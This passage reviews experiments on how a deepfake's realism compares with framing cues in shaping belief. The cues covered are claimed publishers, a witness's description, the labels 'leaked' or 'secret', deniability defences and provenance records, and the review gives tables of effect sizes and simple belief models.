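Two of Groh's experiments varied quality directly. In one, 302 people watched deepfakes of the same speeches with either a voice actor or a synthetic voice trained on recordings of the president. They mistook 17% of the acted versions and 28% of the synthetic ones for real, which lowers $d'$ from about 2.0 to 1.7. In the other, 206 people heard an actor read a speech the president had given and had to say whose voice it was. They identified the actor about 85% of the time from sound alone, but adding genuine footage of the president made them more willing to accept the false voice, and accuracy fell to about 75%.

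In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of quality by removing nearly everything else. An unknown presenter talked about viruses against a plain background, with no publisher and no political content. Each viewer saw one version and rated its accuracy, authenticity and believability from 1 to 7. All three studies took place in 2023.

In the first study (333 people), one group saw the video with a drifting, semi-transparent copy laid over the picture. The overlay looked bad but was not evidence of deceit, yet credibility fell from 6.2 to 5.8. In the second study (355 people), the researchers used a fainter copy, an echo on the voice, or a one-second delay between lips and sound. None significantly lowered credibility relative to the clean video, although 41% of those who saw the delayed version thought somebody had digitally altered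 it, compared with 10% for the clean one.

In the third study (365 people), Wegmann and colleagues used real deepfake tools to replace the presenter's face, voice or both. Only the version with both replaced was significantly less credible than the original, at 5.64 against 6.18. Viewers who thought somebody had altered the video found it less credible, including some who watched the original. The fully synthetic version still scored well above the middle of the scale, although 54% of its viewers thought it was altered. Presumably most of them saw no reason for anyone to lie about measles. The credibility score also averages "authentic" with "accurate" and "believable", so it doesn't distinguish doubt about the recording from doubt about the facts.

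Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, had 75 people rate the realism of pictures that had circulated as disinformation and of similar ones. They then showed 292 people in Britain either the most or the least realistic pictures for ten seconds each. Participants judged 46% of the realistic AI images to be authentic, compared with 33% of the less realistic ones. They were less confident about the realistic images (5.06 out of 7, against 5.40), a gap of about 0.22 SD. The paper prints a $d$ of 1.54 for this gap, but that appears to be the SD itself. Realism seems to have made people unsure more than it convinced them. The realism score combined whether the picture looked like a photograph with whether it showed something that could happen, so a flawless picture of an absurd event would score badly on the second question.

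In *What Looks Good and Familiar Seems Real* (2025), 298 people in China each watched 11 short videos on everyday topics such as health and technology. Some were genuine, and others were the same clips with a different face swapped in. People who rated a video's technical quality one SD higher also rated it about 0.54 SD more real. Familiarity with the content had a much weaker association, at about 0.07 SD. These are correlations, and people who already think a video is real may rate its quality higher for that reason. The experiment varied only the face, and swapping it lowered perceived realness by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. That estimate compares clips of equal perceived quality, so it would miss any drop in realness that occurred because the swap made the clip look worse.

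The table converts these results into SDs, using the published averages and percentages.

| Study | Less realistic version | More realistic version | Belief, less to more realistic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues | Deepfake with actor's voice | Deepfake with synthetic voice | 17% to 28% judged real | 0.27 SD |
| Wegmann and colleagues, first study | Video with a ghosted copy | Clean video | 5.8 to 6.2 out of 7 | 0.4 SD |
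| Wegmann and colleagues, third study | Synthetic face and voice | Recorded face and voice | 5.64 to 6.18 out of 7 | 0.5 SD |
| Farooq and de Vreese | Less realistic AI images | Realistic AI images | 33% to 46% judged authentic | 0.27 SD |
| *What Looks Good and Familiar Seems Real* | Swapped face | Original face | Up 0.1 points out of 7 | 0.06 SD |

By the usual benchmarks, the first four gaps are small to medium, and the gap for the swapped face is well below small. As with the invented voice clones, each gap depends on how different the experimenter made the two versions. In the second Warren-study experiment, where the same participants tried to tell real clips from deepfakes, party mattered more than any of these differences in quality. Washington University in St. Louis reports that half of the Republicans but only 20% of the Democrats accepted a genuine clip of Barack Obama hinting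 at a post-election deal with Russia's president, a gap of about 0.66 SD for the same recording. The content of a fake also mattered. Only 21% of people recognised as fake a clip of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about an opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised as fake one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. But those clips also varied in style, setting and quality, so plausibility alone doesn't explain the difference.

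### Does polish stop paying?

Realism might work as a threshold. Noticeable flaws would reduce belief, but once a fake has none that the audience picks up, further polish would add little. If $q$ is the quality of the fake, $q^*$ the point at which flaws stop being noticeable and $B_0$ the belief that an apparently flawless version gets, then

$$B(q) = B_0 - k\,\max(0,\; q^{*} - q)$$

where $k$ is how quickly belief falls as flaws become more obvious. The claim, the audience and the frame would all affect $B_0$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the minister's clip has $B_0 = 4.5$ on a seven-point scale, $q^* = 6$ on a ten-point quality scale and $k = 0.5$. Belief is 2.5 at quality 2, 3.5 at quality 4, and 4.5 at both 6 and 9. An experimenter who compares the two crude versions finds an effect of a whole point, while one who compares the two polished versions finds none.

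The Wegmann studies seem to fit this, since a synthetic face or voice alone did no significant damage but the two together did. However, each group had only around 90 people, too few to rule out a modest loss from either alone. The small penalty for a swapped face in China also fits. So do the equal results for video and text in the Warren experiment, if most viewers noticed nothing wrong.

Groh's results are harder to reconcile with a threshold. Adding a synthetic voice to deepfakes that were already fairly good raised the share of people fooled by 11 points. People judged genuine videos of the same presidents to be real 86% of the time and the best fakes 28% of the time, so better generators could still have fooled many more people. Those fakes may have been below $q^*$ because people watching for fakes notice more. If so, the threshold is higher for a suspicious audience than for a distracted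 one, and a null result from one audience can't be assumed to hold for the other.

None of these experiments can settle whether the relationship between realism and belief bends. Finding a bend takes at least three levels of realism, and Wegmann's first and third studies and Farooq and de Vreese's compared only two. The Chinese study fitted a straight line to its quality ratings, which cannot reveal a bend. Thresholds presumably also differ between people. If one viewer stops noticing flaws at quality 4 and another at quality 8, their average belief rises more gradually than either person's does, so a group can seem to respond smoothly to realism even when no individual does. A better test would show several quality levels of one clip under one stated origin. Studies that vary both realism and context could then test whether $B_0$ changes with the frame.

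A deepfake may do harm even when viewers don't find it believable. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a 2021 experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, or of the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma giving an anti-immigrant speech. The clips had minor visual glitches and used actors' voices, and viewers rated them far less believable than genuine addresses. Opinions of both politicians still fell, most among their own supporters, although the drop had largely faded by the end of the week. The comparison group watched a genuine address instead of reading the deepfake's words as text, so the study can't show whether a flawed video does more damage than a headline.

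## Experiments that change the claimed publisher or speaker

Other experimenters have kept the content the same and changed its apparent publisher or speaker. If frames matter more than realism, this should change belief a lot. Published effects range from nothing detectable to more than one standard deviation, so much of the difficulty is explaining why they differ.

### A broadcaster's name on a false message

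Forgers often borrow the names of trusted outlets, and some campaigns have cloned whole news websites. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) report what they believe was the first experiment on how such source misattribution affects belief. In May and June 2023 they asked 2,580 WhatsApp users in the UK to imagine that somebody had posted a message, then showed them a realistic mock-up of it for at least 30 seconds. The message opened with "Came across this just now. Worth thinking about." and continued with a piece of news about either climate change or Britain's new voter identification laws.

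The researchers randomly varied whether the news was true or false, and whether it carried the BBC News logo, web address and a link or no source at all. The false versions came from posts that had spread misinformation, and the true versions came from the fact-checkers who had corrected it. One false message claimed that the Sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, while the true version put the cooling at 0.1 to 0.2°C. The researchers chose the BBC because 61% of the British public trusted it, far more than trusted any other news organisation. The study used text messages rather than AI-made media.

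Participants rated the message's accuracy from 0 ("definitely false") to 4 ("definitely true").

| | True message | False message |
|---|---|---|
| BBC News named | 2.01 | 1.89 |
| No source | 1.84 | 1.65 |

Unlike Hovland and Weiss, the researchers included a version with no named source, and the respected name raised belief slightly. Average credibility was 1.95 with the BBC name and 1.75 without it, a gap of 0.21, or about 0.18 SD. (Their text gives 0.25, but the averages in their results table give 0.21.) The gap between true and false messages was 0.16, so the logo affected ratings slightly more than the truth did. Both effects are small. The source accounts for 0.8% of the variation in ratings and truth for 0.5%, and all four averages are close to 2, which means "I am not sure if it is true or false". The comparison with truth also depends on how much the true and false versions differed,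 and both climate messages predicted cooling.

A false message with the BBC name scored about the same as a true message with no source. Vaccari and colleagues regard this as their most important finding, and write that people's responses to false messages with the BBC name were statistically indistinguishable from their responses to true ones. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because when both messages carried the name, the true one still scored 0.125 points higher, and the published confidence intervals are compatible with a lead of about zero to 0.25.

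The experiment doesn't show that the name reduced discernment either. The researchers predicted that it would, because people believe false messages less to begin with, which leaves more room for belief to rise. The name raised belief in false messages by 0.24 points and in true ones by 0.17, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly half the time. The name's effect seems more like that of the invented "verified" badge in the signal detection example, which made people more willing to believe anything that carried it.

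With the name, people also said they were more inclined to stay silent (2.27 against 2.13 on a 0–4 scale) and less inclined to ask the sender for more information (1.55 against 1.78). The increase in willingness to share was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for 18 comparisons. Silence matters on WhatsApp because the platform can't check encrypted messages, so only people in the chat can challenge a false one. Participants were reporting intentions about an imagined chat, though.

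The result suggests that a broadcaster's logo would make people believe the minister's clip slightly more. It can't be used to compare the logo's effect with that of a better voice clone, because a text message has no voice or face to improve. The BBC is also unusually trusted, and the researchers didn't measure how much each participant trusted it beforehand. A forger who used a less trusted outlet's name would probably gain less.

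### A doctor or a fraudster

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) used an actual deepfake in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in the UK read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a video under a minute long in which a woman on a local podcast says she saw a politician, Christian Whittaker, at the wheel. The researchers made the video with a commercial generator trained on footage of an actor. Some viewers first read a warning that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was probably false. A control group read only the briefing.

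The first experiment varied the witness's accent. The researchers expected British participants to find an Indian accent less credible than a British one, as earlier research on real voices had suggested. Instead, the Indian-accented witness produced slightly higher ratings of Whittaker's guilt (partial eta squared 0.010, compared with 0.126 for the warning), and participants thought that video was less likely to be a deepfake. The researchers suspect that participants noticed flaws in the synthetic voice more easily when the accent was familiar. If so, the accent, which was meant to change the speaker's credibility, changed how realistic the fake seemed.

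The second experiment used only the British-accented video and added a short voiceover before it. One version introduced the witness as "Dr Anjali Patel", a respected local GP, and the other as Anjalikumaraswamy Srinivasan, a publicity-seeking socialite with old fraud convictions. Participants then answered four questions about Whittaker's guilt on a scale from −3 to +3. The table gives approximate averages for each group in SDs above the control group, calculated from the published test statistics.

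| Introduction of the witness | No warning | Deepfake warning |
|---|---|---|
| Respected doctor | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Convicted fraudster | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The introduction affected guilt ratings more than the warning did (partial eta squared of 0.103 versus 0.060). Even people who read the warning and heard about the fraud convictions rated Whittaker about one standard deviation guiltier than people who never saw the video. As in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, a warning reduced the influence of a deepfake without removing it.

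The two cues differed most in their effect on perceived authenticity. The warning made people much more likely to think the video was a deepfake (partial eta squared 0.179). The introduction had no measurable effect on this (0.000). About 500 people heard each version, enough to rule out an effect much larger than 0.14 SD. But the introduction changed how reliable people found the information in the video about as much as the warning did (0.061 against 0.062), so a source cue can change belief in a claim without changing belief that the file is genuine. The introduction also changed the accused politician's standing. An experiment that measured only whether people thought the video was a deepfake would have missed both effects.

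Spearing and colleagues had predicted that the warning would work better on the fraudster, because the two reasons for doubt would reinforce each other. It worked better on the doctor. A simple model makes that less surprising. Suppose the belief that the video adds to the accusation is

$$\text{added belief} = g \times w$$

where $g$ is how far the viewer takes the video to be genuine and $w$ is how much weight the viewer gives the witness's word. The warning lowers $g$ and the fraud convictions lower $w$. Lowering $g$ removes more belief when $w$ is high, because a doctor's accusation has more influence to lose. The model fits only roughly. It predicts that the warning removes the same share of the added belief whoever is speaking, but the warning removed about a third with the doctor and a fifth with the fraudster.

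In the model, a witness's character might also reasonably matter to people who have read the warning, because the warning said only that the content was "likely to be false". A viewer could still see some chance that a real woman had made the accusation. Someone certain that the video was fake would have no reason to care whether the woman in it was a doctor, because she never said the words.

The introduction was about the person in the video and did not tell participants that a newsroom had checked the recording or that a rival had released it. The equivalent for the minister's clip would be a line about the aide's honesty. The same indifference to authenticity might not hold for a broadcaster's logo, which implies that the broadcaster stands behind the recording itself.

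The size of the effect should also be interpreted cautiously. A respected doctor and a convicted fraudster differ greatly in credibility, and, as with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, there was no neutral version to compare them with. The witnesses also had different names, and one was much longer and probably less familiar to British participants, which could have affected trust on its own. The deepfake warning is also a frame, so comparing it with the witness descriptions compares two frames. Everyone in the second experiment saw the same fake, so its realism never varied.

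### Names that changed little

Shen, Kasra and colleagues (2018), in *Fake images*, tested source cues on pictures and found no effect. They recruited 3,476 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant saw one of six forged photographs, made by ordinary editing rather than AI, including a bridge collapse in China, an airstrike in Syria and a mouse with a cat's head. The picture appeared with a short description in a mock-up of a web page or social media post. Some mock-ups attributed it to the *New York Times* or Bill Gates, both rated highly trustworthy by students in a pretest. Others attributed it to BuzzFeed or to an unknown person called Rachael Hughes or Mark Smith.

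Average credibility ratings ranged from 1.83 out of 7 for the cat-headed mouse to 4.65 for the bridge. Neither the trustworthiness of the source, the number of likes, nor the trustworthiness of whoever had reshared the post had a significant effect. Based on the published statistics, partial eta squared was about 0.34 for the picture shown and about 0.0005 for the source.

The content of the picture mattered several hundred times as much as the named source, but this is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks. The pictures differed in both plausibility and quality, so the gap between them doesn't measure realism. The mouse, for example, presumably scored badly because people don't expect to see such an animal. The researchers also didn't check whether participants had noticed the source, and they suspect that many hadn't, because participants were paid the same however carefully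 they looked.

*Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* (Dias, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) reports two studies that varied how visible a publisher's name was. Participants saw 24 actual headlines, half true and half false, in the format of Facebook posts. In the first study (562 people), a post had no publisher, the publisher's web address in small grey text, or a large banner with its logo. The second (1,845 people) compared the grey text with the banner. The publisher's visibility did not significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones, or which headlines they were willing to share, in either study.

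These were the headlines' actual publishers, which matters because a name can't add much if it only confirms the impression the headline has already given. The publishers that other participants trusted more tended to be those whose headlines people had already found accurate without seeing any name ($r = 0.73$, where 1 would be a perfect match).

For *When Do Sources Persuade?* (2022), Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess invented an outlet, *24hr Nation*, to avoid the problem of existing reputations. They surveyed 2,497 Americans in October 2020, then surveyed as many of them as they could twice more over the following weeks. They told some participants that the outlet had won an award for independent journalism and met every standard of a media watchdog, and others that it had won a mock prize for bad journalism and severely violated those standards. A control group saw only its name and logo.

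Bad publicity lowered trust in the outlet by 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and about half of the effect on trust remained about six days after participants last received information about the outlet. But the outlet's reputation mostly did not affect how persuasive it was. Participants read an opinion piece, attributed to the outlet's editorial board, in favour of short-time work schemes, under which companies cut hours and the state makes up part of the lost pay. The outlet's reputation made no significant difference to their views on the policy, either straight afterwards or in the final survey.

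Results were mixed on two more partisan topics. Articles supporting gun rights and trade protection each persuaded readers more when the outlet had a good reputation. The gun result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. The trade result held up, but a bad reputation also seemed to make the trade article more persuasive, which is hard to explain as an effect of trust.

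The outcome here was an attitude to a policy, not belief in a claim. Readers can judge the case for subsidised working hours without relying on the outlet, but listeners who want to know whether the minister really spoke of freezing pensions must rely on the recording or on somebody's word. A null result for opinion pieces is therefore weak evidence about whether a claimed source affects belief in fakes.

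### Why the effects differ

Some of the variation comes from how different the sources seem to the audience. In *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* (2024), Traberg, Harjani and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, with 10,541 people, misleading headlines seemed slightly more reliable when they carried the names of real American news outlets than when they carried no name ($d = 0.15$), which is close to the BBC's effect on WhatsApp messages. In the second, 790 people read headlines from invented outlets after seeing a description and a meter that rated each outlet's credibility as high or low. This time the gap was $d = 1.55$.

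| Study | Sources compared | What people judged | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccari and colleagues | BBC News or no source | Accuracy of a text message | 0.18 SD |
| Traberg and colleagues | Real outlets or no source | Reliability of misleading headlines | 0.15 SD |
| Traberg and colleagues | Invented outlets rated high or low | Reliability of misleading headlines | 1.55 SD |
| Spearing and colleagues | Doctor or fraudster | Guilt of the accused | 0.68 SD |
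| Spearing and colleagues | Doctor or fraudster | Whether the video is a deepfake | 0.02 SD |
| Shen and colleagues | Trusted or less trusted source | Credibility of a forged picture | 0.04 SD |

The two large gaps come from experiments that described one source as good and another as bad just before asking for a judgment, so participants may have guessed what the experimenter expected. Comparisons between a real outlet and no source gave results below the usual benchmark for a small effect. These are probably the better guide to what a borrowed logo adds, at least for text, because a forger can use a trusted name but can't make readers compare it with a discredited source such as a convicted fraudster.

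Trust depends on the audience as well as the outlet. In the first of Traberg and colleagues' two experiments, naming an outlet made misleading headlines more believable only when the outlet shared the reader's politics. Vaccari and colleagues describe an experiment in Hong Kong in which attributing a story about the 2019 protests to an opposition newspaper made no difference overall to whether people thought the story false. It did make a difference among supporters of the extradition bill that the protesters opposed, so an average across a divided audience can hide such effects.

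The effect of a publisher's name also depends on how plausible the headline is, according to the last experiment by Dias and colleagues, in which 2,007 people rated headlines with or without the name. The name raised belief when a trusted publisher carried an implausible headline and lowered it when a distrusted publisher carried a plausible one. It did little when the headline and publisher matched. Some of this pattern would appear by chance, because the researchers used the same ratings to measure both a headline's plausibility and the name's effect on belief. But it makes sense that a name would matter most when it conflicts with the headline, which suggests why a null result for genuine publishers may not apply to forged ones. Trusted outlets seldom publish claims that sound absurd, but a forger can create that mismatch by putting a trusted outlet's logo on one.

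The same mismatch can also lead people to doubt true headlines. Dias and colleagues checked 120 headlines that readers had found plausible but that came from distrusted sites. They found that 65 were entirely true and 34 contained some falsehood, and they couldn't determine whether the other 21 were true. Showing the publisher's name would have lowered belief in more true headlines than false ones.

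People also have to notice the source. Vaccari and colleagues kept a single message on the screen for half a minute, and Spearing and colleagues read their introduction aloud with subtitles. Shen and colleagues also imposed a 30-second wait, but their sources appeared in a crowded mock-up, next to a striking picture. People may also see a cue without understanding it. *Virtual lab coats* reports two experiments (525 and 590 people) in which badges verifying an author's identity or credentials had no clear effect on a post's credibility until the researchers explained what the badges meant.

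Finally, only some source cues carry information about whether a claim is true. Prike, Butler and Ecker (2024), in *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, tested 415 people on a simulated social network, where some saw a credibility score from 0 to 100 beside every account. The scores averaged 55 for accounts that posted true claims and 42 for accounts that posted false ones. People who saw the scores believed true claims more and false claims less, whereas the BBC name on WhatsApp had raised belief in both. Participants also had scores of their own, which tended to fall when they shared something false. Every post carried comments that correctly confirmed or refuted it, so the scores may have worked partly by giving people a reason to read those comments.

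## Experiments with the words "leaked", "secret" and "verified"

A forger who can't plausibly attribute a file to a publisher can claim instead that it was never meant to be released. The labels "leaked" and "secret" make a claim about a file's history without relying on anyone's reputation, so if they raise belief, trust in a publisher can't be the reason. "Verified" means that somebody has checked the file.

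### Secret documents

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested whether people think better of information about US foreign policy when they believe it was secret. In the first experiment, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

The second experiment used two real government papers from 1995 about whether the United States should try to stop Belarus selling fighter jets to Peru. *Want your report to be read and believed?* (Roggeveen, 2013) reports that the State Department paper supported intervening and the National Security Council paper opposed it. Everyone read both. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified and which as always public, so the result can't be due to one paper being better argued. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info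 Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports that, on a scale from 1 to 11, participants rated the quality of the information at an average of 7.46 when they thought it had been secret and 6.93 when they thought it had been public, a gap of about a twentieth of the scale's length.

In the third experiment, everyone read the same 1978 memo by National Security Council staff about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. According to the researchers' account, quoted in Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (2013), people who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate than people who thought it had always been public. They also judged the council's actions wiser. This design avoids a weakness of the second experiment, where participants saw a "secret" paper next to a "public" one and could easily have guessed what the researchers expected. However,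 the third experiment probably had only about 50 participants, since Richey reports a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of the information and ratings of the decision, with a $p$-value of 0.003.

These results apply only partly to fakes. Participants were told that the government had released the papers under the Freedom of Information Act, so they had no reason to doubt that the papers were genuine. The word "secret" improved their opinion of the contents, but a forger's caption must first persuade people that the material is real. The topics were also obscure. According to a reader who commented on Schneier's post, the researchers chose them because people would already have attitudes about familiar ones. Most listeners to the minister's clip, by contrast, will already have a view about pensions.

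### Why secrecy might persuade

Richey summarises three reasons that Travers and colleagues suggest for the effect, all of which involve people treating secrecy as a sign of quality. Secret information is sometimes better, especially in matters of strategy. People know from their own secrets, and from gossip, that hidden things tend to be interesting. Governments also behave as though secrets were valuable.

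It is less clear whether this is a mistake. Dick Heuer objected under Richey's post that preferring classified reports is a bias only if they are less likely to be right, and that nobody had shown this. Another commenter replied that favouring secret information can be a useful rule, but that it fails when secrecy becomes a weaker sign of reliability, as it would if officials marked too much secret. The word "secret", like an outlet's name, is good evidence only while it is hard to misuse, and anyone can type "leaked" into a caption.

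Several of Schneier's readers offered another explanation, based on the speaker's honesty rather than the quality of the information. Nicholas Bohm pointed out that governments defend keeping high-level minutes secret by saying it lets people speak frankly. If so, readers can reasonably expect a once-secret document to be franker than one written for publication. This explanation seems to fit the minister's clip better, because ministers have reason to avoid discussing a pension freeze in public before an election, so a private remark to an aide would be more informative than a press conference.

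If secrecy signals quality, the word "secret" should make readers rate a table of troop numbers more highly, just as it would a private conversation. If secrecy signals sincerity, the word should matter most where the speaker has a reason to lie in public, and do little for the table. The papers about fighter jets contained both facts and officials' opinions, so the secrecy experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

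In *The Illicit Aura of Information*, Sauter argues that when hackers dump private emails online without an established news organisation to interpret them, readers take the emails as honest because they are raw, and assume that whatever somebody hid must be incriminating. One of Sauter's two cases is the 2009 theft of nearly 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Climate sceptics seized on a discussion of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Several inquiries found no misconduct, and the phrases were professional shorthand for ordinary statistical work. Sauter thinks expert explanations don't help much in such cases, because anyone who knows enough to explain the emails looks like part of the concealment. The essay argues from two leaks that produced famous conspiracy theories, so it can't show how often people read leaks this way.

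A leak story can also make poor quality less suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that genuine clips and fakes are equally common, and that 5% of ordinary genuine clips and 81% of crude fakes sound bad. A clip that sounds bad then has about a 6% chance of being genuine. If the caption describes a secret recording, and 60% of genuine secret recordings sound bad because people make them on phones inside jackets, that chance rises to about 43%.

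| Type of clip | Genuine ones that sound bad | Crude fakes that sound bad | Probability that a bad-sounding clip is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 81% | 6% |
| Presented as a secret recording | 60% | 81% | 43% |

The same reasoning should make listeners suspicious of a supposedly secret recording that sounds too clean. If 40% of genuine secret recordings sound clean but 90% of good fakes do, a clean one has only a 31% chance of being genuine. A realistic fake of a leak would therefore need the rustling jacket. Audiences may not reason this way, but if they do, the effect of "leaked" will depend on how the file sounds.

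### Leaked emails and a leaked video

*Leaked emails and American political knowledge* (Sorensen, 2018), a Stanford thesis prompted by the email leaks of the 2016 US election, tested leaks more directly. In an online experiment, people generally found leaked emails more credible than other kinds of political information from anonymous sources. Neither type has a named source to vouch for it, so a publisher's reputation can't explain the difference. But a leaked email is a document, supposedly in the words of the person it concerns, whereas an anonymous source often only describes events. Readers may have preferred documents to descriptions, whether or not anybody had leaked them.

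In the third study of *The detection of political deepfakes*, Appel and Prietzel (2022) showed 445 people in Germany an invented news article saying that a whistleblowing website had leaked a video of Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister. The article said that Johnson might have recorded the video when the Brexit negotiations seemed to be failing, and had decided a few days later not to publish it. Half of the participants watched the video, a deepfake, before reading the article, and half only read the article.

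People who saw the deepfake rated the article's accuracy at 3.13 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.98 among people who didn't see it. The difference is about 0.10 SD, which chance could easily produce, and the data rule out a gain much larger than 0.3 SD. Ratings of Johnson's leadership were also nearly the same (3.68 and 3.60). Political interest mattered more, since accuracy ratings were 0.40 points lower for each additional SD of interest.

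The result fits the hypothesis that frames matter more than realism, because a story about a leaked video was as credible without the video as with it. But both average ratings were below the middle of the scale, so the typical participant leaned towards thinking the article false. Many viewers in Appel and Prietzel's earlier studies had recognised the same video as a deepfake, so a better one might have made the story more credible. Appel and Prietzel also cite a 2021 experiment by Hwang and colleagues with the opposite result, in which a false article about Mark Zuckerberg seemed more credible and persuasive when a deepfake accompanied it.

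Every participant in the Johnson study read that the video was a leak, so the study can't show what effect the word had. Travers and colleagues varied secrecy but used genuine documents, and Sorensen compared different kinds of material. None of these studies gave some people an AI-made recording captioned "leaked" and others the same recording without the caption. The older results suggest that the word would slightly raise belief in the minister's clip among people who already thought the recording was real. They are a poor guide to how it would affect doubters, and it might make some of them more suspicious.

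### Denying a leaked message

Someone whose words have leaked can say that the leak is a forgery. Cryptographers have tried to make such denials credible, for example to protect dissidents. In Off-the-Record, a protocol from 2004, Alice and Bob share a secret key, which the sender's software uses to compute a tag for each message. A valid tag tells Alice that Bob wrote the message, because only the two of them have the key and she didn't write it herself. The tag can't prove this to anyone else, because Alice could have made it. WhatsApp and Signal now use successors to this protocol, so a leaked message from either app carries no cryptographic proof of who wrote it, and in theory nobody should trust a screenshot of one.

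Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues (2023), in *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?*, tested whether people think this way. They asked 1,200 Americans, in two surveys of 600, to imagine being jurors in the bribery trial of a fictional governor, Arden Fowler. The main evidence was a screenshot of a text message, which the prosecution called "The Leak". Each participant then saw one of six defences. One was a bare statement that the screenshot was fake. In two others, expert cryptographers testified, with or without jargon, that the app left no proof of authorship. The other three involved an app that made forging a conversation trivial. Participants either learned that it existed, heard that the governor had sent fake messages on purpose to make any leak unreliable, or used a forgery tool themselves.

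In the first survey, with 100 people per defence, 66% of those who saw the bare denial thought the governor had definitely or probably taken the bribe, and 5% thought he probably hadn't. With each of the other defences, between 13% and 29% believed the accusation, and the most common answer was that guilt and innocence were equally likely. The most effective defence was letting people forge a message themselves, after which 13% believed the accusation and 34% believed the denial.

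Most participants already knew that screenshots can be faked. About 20% of participants across both surveys had faked one, and another 51% thought they could. But most of those who saw only a denial didn't apply that knowledge to the screenshot until something in the trial prompted them to. This is evidence that audiences keep giving a type of recording the weight it deserved when it was hard to forge, a possibility that the Bayes' rule example left open.

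The bare denial and the other defences differed by about 0.8 to 1.3 SDs, whereas better and worse versions of a fake differed by 0.5 SDs or less. Everyone saw the same screenshot, so the whole difference came from what people heard about its possible origin. However, the comparison overstates the effect of framing, because the defences were arguments with evidence, and no social media caption is that thorough. Reitinger and colleagues also acknowledge that a defendant who offers no evidence in court may look guilty, which would make the bare denial an unusually weak baseline. A text message also has no voice or face whose realism could count against the denial.

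Reitinger and colleagues first wrote a version in which somebody leaked a politician's private messages to the press. The four people who tried it struggled to decide whether to believe the denial, because they wanted to know about the politician's history and the political situation. The researchers therefore moved the story to a courtroom, where people are used to judging on limited evidence. Outside a courtroom, what people already think of a politician may well decide how they judge both the leak and the denial.

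### Verified files and false claims

Ordinary email is harder to deny than a WhatsApp message because many providers' servers automatically sign outgoing messages to fight spam. When WikiLeaks published emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016, the campaign suggested that somebody had doctored them. As Reitinger and colleagues recount, security researchers then used the servers' signatures to show that nobody had altered the messages.

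Those emails also gave rise to the Pizzagate conspiracy theory, Sauter's other case. Its followers decided that words such as "cheese pizza" in the emails of John Podesta, the campaign's chairman, were code for child abuse, and a man eventually fired a rifle in the Washington restaurant they had named. A valid signature on an email shows that the text matches what passed through the server, but it has no bearing on what the text means, which was the subject of the theory. A provenance record has the same limit, since it covers a file's history but not the claim in the caption.

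Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested how provenance information affects people's trust in media and their belief in the claims attached to it. They showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock Twitter feed with nine images and videos. Five posts matched their claims. The other four were either composites of several pictures or genuine pictures with misleading claims. Participants rated how far they agreed with each claim, from 1 to 5, and how much they trusted each item. They then rated the same posts again with a small icon on each picture that opened a panel based on the C2PA standard. The panel listed who had signed the file, when, and what edits they had made.

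For about half of the participants, every record was in order. The others saw some records marked "incomplete", meaning somebody had edited the file with software that didn't update the record, and some marked "invalid", meaning somebody had tampered with the record. The researchers did not explain these terms, because platforms seldom explain new labels. The table gives the average change in agreement with the claims, and its last column gives the change in discernment.

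| Record shown | Posts with accurate claims | Posts with misleading claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order, like every other record in the feed | +0.02 | −0.35 | +0.37 |
| In order, in a feed where others were not | +0.20 | −0.25 | +0.45 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 | +0.41 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 | −0.67 |

Valid provenance records improved discernment, mostly because they exposed composite images. Agreement with the claims about those images fell by 0.82 to 0.92 points. Invalid records reduced discernment because they lowered belief in honest posts more than in deceptive ones. The average rating for honest content with an invalid record dropped from about 3.8 to 2.6, so people went, on average, from leaning towards a true claim to leaning against it.

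The rows contain different posts, and everyone saw the plain feed first, so some of the change could come from rating the posts twice. Feng and colleagues also compared people who saw the same genuine news article with either an incomplete record or one that was in order, which is a cleaner test. The incomplete record lowered agreement by 0.43 points more. Participants seem to have taken a fault in the record for a fault in the content. Feng and colleagues expect incomplete and invalid records to be common for a long time after platforms introduce provenance records, because much editing software won't support the standard. Until that changes, an incomplete record would be weak evidence that a picture is deceptive. Somebody who wanted to discredit a genuine recording of the minister could also circulate a copy with a deliberately damaged record.

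Even a perfect record can mislead people about a genuine photograph. One photograph in the collection showed a meteor passing behind a volcano, and it had circulated with the claim that the meteor fell into the volcano. The meteor had probably landed about 10 km away. On unaltered "lifestyle" pictures, which are meant to intrigue people, the records raised agreement with the claims by 0.21 points but brought people no closer to the truth on average, presumably because they raised belief in a misleading claim along with a true one.

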